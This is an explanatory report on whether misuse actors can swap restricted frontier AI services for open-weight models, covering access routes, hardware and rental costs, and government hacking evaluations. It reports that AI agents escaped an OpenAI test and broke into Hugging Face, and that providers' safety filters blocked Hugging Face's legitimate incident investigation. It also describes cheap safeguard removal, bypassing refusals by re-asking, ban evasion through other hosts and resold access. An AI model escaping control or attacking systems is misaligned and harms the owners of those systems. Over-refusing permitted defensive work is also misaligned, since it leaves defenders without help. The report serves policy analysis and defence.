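# Which misuse actors can replace restricted frontier AI services with open models

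## The actors, the restrictions and the ways around them

Developers of the most capable AI models restrict who may use them and for what, because a model that helps a programmer find bugs can also help an intruder break into a system. These restrictions work as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, run and alter, and people turned away by a restricted service can try those instead. Substitution means using a published model for a harmful task that a restricted service would refuse, detect or be unavailable for. The restrictions add little safety if almost anyone can substitute. If substitution takes money and expertise, they may still stop the least capable people, and it then matters whether those people could have caused catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or the lasting failure of essential services.

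Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets, switched from commercial models to an open one in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its own systems. An autonomous AI agent had broken in, and the staff wanted a language model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The research institute ORF Middle East named Anthropic's Fable 5 as one of the commercial models that refused.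 It also reported that the intruder was a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test OpenAI was running with the safety filters off.

A criminal who was refused or banned could make the same switch to GLM-5.2 with similar staff and machines, but few criminals have either.

### What providers restrict, and why publication ends it

A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, while developers of open-weight models publish them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements between full secrecy and full openness. Some companies offer a model only through an app. Others let customers' software send it requests, or let customers train it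 further on the company's servers. Most models called "open source" come with their weights but without the training data and code, and some carry restrictive licences. The missing data and code and the licence terms matter little for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run and change the model.

A restricted frontier service is one of the most capable closed models, available only through its provider. The provider can train the model to decline harmful requests and add separate filters to block what the training misses. It can also monitor use for abuse, ban the accounts responsible, and ask customers to prove who they are, which makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. The tightest restriction is a list of approved customers. ORF Middle East describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without the safety filters. Anthropic supplied it only to about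 150 organizations, approved in consultation with the US government, which had to be cyber defenders or operators of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face was neither, and had only Fable 5 at the time of the attack.

Nearly all of this happens on the provider's servers and depends on every request passing through them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can apply monitoring, filters and bans universally once the weights are public, because anyone can run a private copy. The model's training to refuse remains in the weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it with further training, known as safeguard removal. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals without further training by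 asking again a few times.

Developers cannot recall a published model either. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined users can look for a copy that others have stored or reposted.

Removing dangerous material from the training data before training is a partial exception. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. It makes the model worse at the dangerous task for every user, rather than controlling who can use it.

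### Three classes of actor

Low-skill opportunists are individuals or loose groups with little money or training who use whatever tools are easy to get and pick targets that are easy to reach. Organized criminal groups seek profit and have specialists, a budget and access to criminal suppliers. State-backed actors are government units, or groups working for a government, that have skilled staff and plan far ahead.

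The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, made similar distinctions between attackers in January 2024, when it forecast how much AI would help each kind over the following two years. The table below condenses the one in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant", where uplift means what AI adds to an attacker's ability.

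| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organized cybercrime | Hacktivists, opportunistic criminals and the less skilled hackers-for-hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Capability | Expert in both AI and hacking, with ample resources | Competent hackers whose resources have some limits | Beginners with few resources |
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
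| Phishing, deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's columns do not match the three classes exactly, because it grouped organized crime with all but the strongest states. A good ransomware gang, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, may be closer in skill to a mid-ranking intelligence service than to a teenager with a downloaded tool.

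The NCSC predicted the largest gain for the least skilled actors, in phishing. That rating measures improvement and gives little indication of the level a novice reaches. The NCSC expected AI to help novices break into more accounts and devices, but not to help them move from one compromised machine to the next. It judged that more advanced uses would need expertise, money and good training data. It thought some highly capable states might hold enough malware to train a model to write code that security filters miss. Organized groups would almost certainly sell packaged AI tools to anyone willing to pay, which would give novices some capability.

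Parts of this forecast are now out of date. The NCSC had assumed no major breakthrough in AI, but allowed for a "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread. In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The NCSC had predicted that AI would give little or no help with this kind of work. However, the agents used frontier models with their filters off, so the episode is evidence of what AI can do, not of what a novice can obtain. The NCSC's expectation that AI would improve old methods more than it created new ones has held up better. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still describing the danger that way in November 2026.

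In its 2025 follow-up assessment, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Everyone else would rely on off-the-shelf models. What most attackers can do with AI therefore depends heavily on which existing models they can access.

### Budgets and manpower

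The NCSC gives no figures for its classes. The American research organization RAND (2024) supplied some in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect closed models from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same levels to the theft of research know-how.

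| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; well-resourced terrorist organizations; insiders |
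| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Low-skill opportunists belong at OC1, organized criminal groups mostly at OC3, and state-backed actors at OC4 and OC5. The lone professional hacker at OC2 is harder to group, with a criminal specialist's skill but a budget closer to an opportunist's. Such a hacker may be able to set up an open model but unable to pay for the largest ones.

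RAND describes the scale's levels as thresholds along a continuum, so real actors fall between them. The levels rate operations, not organizations. A criminal group that would spend $1 million on attacking a bank may spend $5,000 on attacking a batch of small firms, and the smaller budget has to cover the cost of running a model. RAND's experts were rating the ability to steal weights, which only partly overlaps with the ability to run a model. An amateur with $1,000 to spend may already own a powerful gaming computer, while an experienced intruder may never have installed a language model. The budgets probably understate the resources available to states because, as RAND notes, states reuse tools and infrastructure from earlier operations.

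### Intent

The NCSC listed intent and capability in separate rows, and the two do vary separately. The clearest example is terrorists, who can have almost any level of skill and funding. RAND put well-resourced terrorist organizations at OC3, the same level as the major criminal groups. A lone attacker with the same cause, no training and a few hundred dollars is at OC1 at best.

The ability to cause catastrophic harm is likewise separate from the intent to do so. A ransomware gang may have the people and money to attack a hospital system or a power grid but see no profit in mass deaths. A state may be far more capable but hold back for fear of retaliation. Someone who wants mass casualties may have no practical means of causing them. Estimates of how many people could misuse an open model therefore don't measure how many would use it to kill.

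Intent also affects how hard a person will try. The NCSC called its lowest class opportunistic, and an opportunist whose request is refused may pick another target or another crime. A committed attacker with equally poor skills may spend months on forums learning to install a model. Determination can make up for some missing skill when installing a model, but probably for less when the task itself takes expertise that neither the person nor the model has.

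### Four routes to another model

An actor can run an open-weight model on its own machine without an account, so no model provider sees its requests or can cut off its access. The actor has to own a computer large enough for the model and know how to set the model up.

An actor can also rent the hardware from a cloud company, by the hour or the month, instead of buying it, but this leaves a customer record and a payment record. The cloud company may cut off a machine that others report for attacks, but because it is only renting out a computer, it does not normally see what the customer asks the model. Running a model on either an owned or a rented machine is self-hosting.

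Using a hosted open model takes neither hardware of one's own nor much skill. A company runs the model and sells access to it, and customers send requests much as they would to a frontier service. The host can log and filter those requests and ban the sender, but other companies can host the same weights, so a banned user can try another host. The developer has no control over this once the weights are public. AISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services.

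The remaining route is stolen or resold access, in which the actor uses a model through another customer's credentials or an unauthorized reseller. The model may be open, but this route is especially attractive because it can provide a frontier model, with no loss of capability. An actor who gets a frontier model this way has evaded the restrictions without switching to an open model. The provider's refusals and monitoring still apply, and the access ends when the provider or the rightful customer notices. Attackers appear to use both open models and resold access. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing the rise to agentic attack frameworks, which let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion with little human input, "combined with cheap,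 capable open models or illegal API resellers."

### A test for substitution

An actor can replace a restricted frontier service with an open model for a given task when it has the money and skill for at least one way of accessing such a model, and when the model, combined with what the actor can already do, is good enough for the task.

Hugging Face met both the access and capability conditions. It had machines and engineers, and GLM-5.2 was able to analyse the log. An amateur at OC1 might meet the access condition by using a hosted model for a few dollars but fail on capability, because the task demands judgement that neither the amateur nor the model has. A criminal group may instead fail on access, if the only open model good enough is too expensive to run privately and the group does not trust a host with its plans.

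An open model can be good enough for a crime without matching the frontier. AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, a lag that does not matter for much ordinary crime. The NCSC judged in 2024 that public models already largely spared attackers the work of building their own for simple operations such as spear-phishing (sending deceptive messages to chosen people). A frontier provider that refuses to write such a message today does little to hinder the sender.

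The actor's own skill matters because people and models can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Ten experienced intruders can make good use of a model that writes working code but loses track of a long operation, since they can do the planning themselves. A novice also needs the model to plan the operation and notice when something has gone wrong. The same open model may therefore replace a restricted service adequately for the group but poorly for the novice, even if both can download it. This can change as open models improve, because a better model can bring a task within reach of an actor whose own skills haven't improved.

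## What it costs to run and modify an open model

An actor who wants to run an open model privately needs a computer with enough fast memory to hold it. The processor works through the model's parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and it can do this quickly only if the parameters are in memory right beside it. Graphics cards, or GPUs, have this kind of memory. The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes, and most data center cards have 80 or more. A model too large for one card needs several, and the price rises with each card added.

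### How much memory a model needs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds up three parts:

memory needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written, so it grows with the length of the task. The overhead is the memory that supporting software uses. Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter and a text of about 8,000 tokens, and allowed roughly 7 gigabytes for the cache and 2 for overhead. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 14.6 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 23.8 gigabytes. This just fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

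Longer tasks lower these limits. Some models now write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that this raises the cache to about 16 gigabytes. The 24-gigabyte card then has room for only about 11 billion parameters, and the 32-gigabyte card for about 25 billion. A computer intrusion is likely to be a long task because it produces a long record of commands and results.

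The figure of 0.54 bytes assumes quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers have usually published models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision the 27-billion-parameter model would fill 54 gigabytes, too much for either gaming card. Rounding the parameters to about four bits cuts this to roughly a quarter. It also makes the model faster, because the processor has less data to fetch for each token. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually only a little at four bits and more below that. Few users have to quantize a model themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of open models that lack safeguards, notes that developers often upload quantized versions of existing models for others.

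A model of 120 billion parameters needs about 65 gigabytes for its weights at the same precision. With the same allowances for cache and overhead, the total is 74 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's H100, a common data-center card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A long task would raise the total to about 83 gigabytes and require a 96-gigabyte card. These totals are approximate because the size of the cache depends on the model's design.

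Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is far larger. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they alone need eighteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes somewhat more memory, because Moonshot left several parts at higher precision and the cache also needs space. Servers usually hold eight cards, so a more realistic minimum is three servers with 24 cards in total. Fewer cards are needed if they are newer. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented graphics cards, states in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 cards can run the model. Each B300 has about 288 gigabytes, which gives the server 2.3 terabytes.

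K3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it much faster than it would be if every token involved all of its parameters. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them plus two that are always in use. Only 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total, are used for each token. At four bits per parameter, the processor has to read about 52 gigabytes per token instead of 1,400. The design saves hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be available.

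Since so few parameters are active at once, an owner short of money could keep the experts in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper than a graphics card's. On the Hugging Face discussion page for Moonshot AI's model, one user proposed doing this with second-hand parts for $6,230 to $9,150 and predicted three to six tokens a second. The user had not built the machine. The plan assumed about 50 billion active parameters, half the true number, so the machine might run at half the predicted speed. Other users called the prices impossible. One estimated that new memory would cost about $50,000, and another quoted a second-hand price that works out at about $22,000 for the 1.5 terabytes required.

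A third contributor to the discussion ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller open model, on old servers that cost about $2,200 each. Compressed to about two bits per parameter, the model wrote about 15 tokens a second, but only after the contributor rewrote large parts of the software. So a skilled hobbyist can run quite a large model at home for a few thousand dollars, but someone who has never installed a model could not.

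### Buying, renting and paying a host

The smallest setup is cheap enough that its price matters little to anyone. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made its estimate in 2025, not counting the rest of the computer, and many gamers already own a similar card. The *Cloud GPU Rental* price index for December 3, 2026 lists an older 24-gigabyte gaming card at $0.17 to $0.22 an hour. At the higher rate, $2,500 pays for more than 15 months of continuous rental. Buying a card therefore makes little financial sense for a short operation, and an offender would do it mainly for secrecy.

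Renting hardware for a 120-billion-parameter model can cost well under a dollar an hour. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, Nvidia's GB10 chip, with 119 gigabytes of memory, typically rented for $0.37 an hour in mid-November and the 80-gigabyte A800 card for $0.47, but there were only seven offers for the two combined. A 96-gigabyte workstation card was easier to find, at $1.38 to $1.46. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists it at $2.19 from a single provider, Massed Compute, and the H100 at $2.73. Estimates for the H100 vary with the method. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals in October but a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

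K3 costs far more to run. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28, so a server with eight of them costs $86.80 an hour, or about $62,500 for a month of continuous use. Twenty-four H100s would cost a little less, $70.80 an hour at EconoTimes' price of $2.95 each, but the renter would have to make three servers work as one. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends 64 or more cards, and 64 B300s would cost about $500,000 a month. That recommendation presumably suits a company with many customers, since a single user can accept slower answers.

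Purchase prices for data-center cards are harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes AI chips as costing "tens of thousands of dollars each". If that means at least $20,000, eight cards for K3 cost at least $160,000 and eighteen H100s at least $360,000, excluding servers, networking and electricity.

A hosted open model costs much less than a private copy because the host shares its hardware among many customers. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. A user who kept K3 generating 50 tokens a second all day would get 4.3 million tokens for about $65, plus the cost of the input. Renting the eight-card server for the same day costs $2,083. Smaller models are cheaper. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists one host at $0.135 per million input tokens and $0.54 per million output tokens,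 and another with prices starting at a cent.

| Model | Minimum hardware | To buy the cards | To rent, per hour | To rent, per month without a break | Hosted, per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 billion parameters | One 24 GB gaming card | Under $2,500 (for a 32 GB card, 2025) | $0.17–0.22 | $120–160 | $0.45 / $2.70 |
| About 120 billion | One card or chip with at least 80 GB | Tens of thousands of dollars for a data-center card | $0.37–2.95 | $270–2,100 | $0.135 / $0.54 |
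| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Eight B300s | $160,000 or more | $86.80 | $62,500 | $3 / $15 |

GPU rents may soon change. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, describes a sudden surplus of servers in late 2026, but EconoTimes found that rents for the H200, a card between the H100 and the B300, rose 14.7 percent in a single week. The gaps between the three model sizes are so wide that even if rents halved or doubled, K3 would still be in a different cost class from the other two.

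### What a gaming card can run

Cheap hardware restricts an actor to smaller and therefore weaker models. Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. On average, the small models matched the others' scores 6 to 12 months later. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and a little over seven months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare answers and vote for the better one.

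These figures are based on data up to August 2025. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The two estimates use different measures and periods, but together they suggest that someone limited to a gaming card is perhaps two to eight months behind someone who can run the largest open models.

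Open models that run on a laptop have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Between those dates, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only after heavy quantization, which may make it perform worse than its score implies. Even allowing for a large drop in performance, the same laptop can do much more than it could two years earlier.

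If a harmful task stays equally difficult, hardware requirements therefore protect against it only temporarily. About a year after a frontier model can do the task, a model running on a gaming card may well be able to do it too. The protection lasts longer if the task keeps getting harder, as happens when defenders use the newest models to fix the flaws that older models can find.

### Removing safeguards and adding skill

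Undoing a downloaded model's training to refuse harmful requests is cheap. Researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about one percent, using a single graphics card and less than $200 of computing. Lin and colleagues describe a newer approach that needs no further training and tends to cost less. They found that people often automate the work with published scripts, and called the barrier to making these modified models "alarmingly low".

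Removing safeguards is harder on larger models but still possible. People have done it to large open models within days of release, and have also done it to Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which has about a trillion parameters. When Moonshot published K3, nobody outside the company knew whether safeguards could be removed from the newest and largest models. Removing them has made some models perform measurably worse or behave differently in other ways, which matters more for a long and difficult operation than for writing a threatening message.

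Most users need none of this skill, because others share the altered copies. Lin and colleagues traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derived from one another and from training datasets, and identified 11,598 that lacked safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84, and every one produced harmful content. The count includes some models that never had safeguards to remove. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular of all with over 19 million downloads, most of which probably had nothing to do with crime. The count is therefore a poor measure of misuse, but it shows that altered copies are easy to get. Once one skilled person has altered a model, anyone who can install the original can install the altered copy instead.

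Making a model better at a harmful task is a separate and more expensive step. Removing a model's refusals makes it try to answer any question but adds no knowledge. Lin and colleagues distinguish retraining that only removes refusals from retraining on harmful material, which aims to improve the model's malicious output. The second kind is also common on Hugging Face. A model trained on hateful or criminal text will produce more of it, but finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system is far harder.

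Training a model in a difficult skill takes more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb for retraining a whole model is 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store each parameter, a correction for it, and a running record of past corrections. The 27-billion-parameter model would need 432 gigabytes, or six H100s instead of one gaming card, and K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters need far less. An attacker with enough money can get the hardware, but may not be able to buy good examples of the task or hire people able to judge the results. For malware, the NCSC expected only some highly capable states to have enough good examples. If developers leave dangerous material out of a model's original training, removing its refusals does not supply that knowledge, so an attacker has to take the more expensive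 step of training the model further.

### The costs against each attacker's budget

We can compare these prices with the budgets in RAND's attacker levels, which range from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state with $1 billion and several years. In the table below, a "long job" means that K3 reads ten million tokens and writes one million. Moonshot would charge $45 for this, or less if much of the input were repeated, because recently processed text costs a tenth as much. The table omits stolen or resold access because criminal sellers set its price, which has little to do with the cost of hardware.

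| Attacker and budget | Own hardware | Rented hardware | Hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunist (OC1, $1,000) | A small model, if there is already a gaming computer at home | A 120-billion-parameter model for the whole operation; K3 for 11 hours | K3 for about 22 long jobs |
| Lone professional (OC2, $10,000) | A model of up to 40 billion parameters on a new gaming card | A 120-billion-parameter model for the whole operation; K3 for less than five days | K3 for about 220 long jobs |
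| Organized criminal group (OC3, $1 million) | K3, for at least a sixth of the budget | K3 for several months, at $62,500 a month | K3, at little cost compared with the budget |
| Leading state-backed group (OC4, $10 million) | K3 on several servers | K3 on 64 cards for a year, for $6.1 million | Affordable, but the host sees the requests |
| Most capable states (OC5, $1 billion) | Any open model | Any open model | Affordable, but the host sees the requests |

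Few kinds of access are too expensive for these actors. An opportunist can afford everything except a private copy of the largest model, K3, for more than a few hours. A lone professional can afford that copy for a few days. An organized group can afford it for longer but would notice the expense, and might reserve K3 for its most valuable targets. The cost is trivial for a state.

The skill required also depends on where the model runs and how large it is. Using a hosted model takes an account and perhaps a few lines of code. Running a small model on a rented or owned card takes an afternoon for someone comfortable with computers, and longer for others. Moonshot AI's page for K3 gives ready-made commands to start the model, but they need a large enough machine, and an operator still has to connect the cards and fix whatever fails. A group of ten experienced professionals can probably do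 this or hire somebody who can, but most opportunists can't.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security risks of generative AI, argues that the resource barrier "has collapsed". It says that open weights, models that run on consumer hardware and cheap hosted access together put the best generative abilities within reach of "almost any motivated individual". It adds that local use leaves no cloud account or record with a provider, which makes offenders harder to identify. Each of these claims is sound, but they apply to different models. The model that leaves no record is the small one on a gaming card, while the one closest to the frontier is cheap only through a host, which can read every request. Someone therefore has to choose between secrecy and capability on a budget of $1,000, but can have most of both with $1 million.

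### What still stands in a user's way

Users who access an open model through a hosting company do not need to rent or buy hardware, but the host has some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the model. Users have to open an account and pay, and both steps create records. The host can also ask for identification and give its records to the police, though users can look for a host with laxer checks. Hosts normally offer the model as its developer published it, with its refusals intact. Users who want an altered copy have to find a host that offers one or run it themselves on rented or owned hardware.

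Renting hardware exposes a customer less, but the exposure grows with the size of the rental. A company that rents out thousands of gaming cards has little reason to wonder about a customer who spends $150 a month, but a new customer who wants a B300 server for $62,500 a month stands out, especially if the payment comes from an unusual source. A criminal group that can afford K3 may worry more about being noticed than about the price.

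Effort is harder to measure. One enthusiast in the discussion of K3, who enjoyed the work, reported spending weeks to months on a home system with 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. RAND's OC1 attacker has several days for the entire operation. Even a small obstacle can deter such an attacker, unless they are unusually determined.

For tasks that open models can do well enough, if cost and skill determine who switches, restrictions on frontier services should mainly deter people without much money, skill or determination. Organized groups and states should be able to switch whenever a provider refuses or bans them, choosing among the routes more for secrecy and convenience than for price. Opportunists should mostly use hosted services, ready-made altered models or resold accounts, and hardly ever run something like K3 on their own servers.

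The prediction would be in doubt if capable groups that could afford to run the largest open models kept using restricted frontier services despite the risk of bans and exposure. The open models might not be good enough for their purposes, in which case the restrictions would be holding back more than the least capable actors. Alternatively, providers might be enforcing the restrictions so loosely that nobody needs to switch.

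## How much capability an actor gives up by switching

A group that can afford to run any open model may still find them all too weak for its purposes. Hacking is the easiest use to check, because government institutes and security companies have run open and closed models through the same tests.

### The UK comparison of July 2026

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack. The short tasks include finding flaws in programs, breaking into websites and defeating encryption, and AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security work, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

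GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, including the hardest, though that result is the least certain because the level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The simulated attack is on a company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months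 older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for one particular step or had lost track of a long operation.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, so the lag had shortened. Open models had also become much cheaper than the closed models they matched. The prices per task below cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

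| Open model | Closed model it matched on the short tasks | Cost per task, open / closed | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. One Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4-Pro. The extra runs help an attacker only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, rather than getting stuck at the same step every time.

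The comparison has other limits. The simulated network has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so both open and closed models would probably do worse against a real company. AISI tested only hacking and warned against applying the lag to other fields. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so an attacker who tuned one might do somewhat better.

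*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained its open model, gpt-oss, on hacking challenges in 2025 to make it as capable as possible, much as a malicious user might. The tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The experiment covered only one model and is more than a year old, but few attackers could tune a model better than its developer.

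A second government institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was no longer the best closed model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and must write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack V8. It earns credit for each milestone on the way to full control. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the milestones, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57 percent.

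Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38 and 41 percent on ExploitBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score. Some early press coverage had put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to both models at carrying out long tasks by itself.

### Newer models on both sides

AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open models would match the latest closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71 percent for GPT-5.5, 69 percent for Mythos Preview and 49 percent for Opus 4.7.

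*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests that the British and American institutes ran when K3 came out in July. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

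In this round of testing, K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. These scores include credit for partial progress, which may be worth little to an attacker. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average. The institutes called their assessment preliminary because they had run only a small set of tests.

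The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran K3 on its own hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed any of these scenarios by the end of 2025. K3 failed every task that involved an open-ended search for flaws in real systems, though it made some progress. Irregular thought open models trailed less in security knowledge than in reliability over a long operation, such as recovering from setbacks and turning a partial success into a finished attack.

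Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap again. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then withheld the weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It still trailed the leaders on longer tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.

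Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed the open model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

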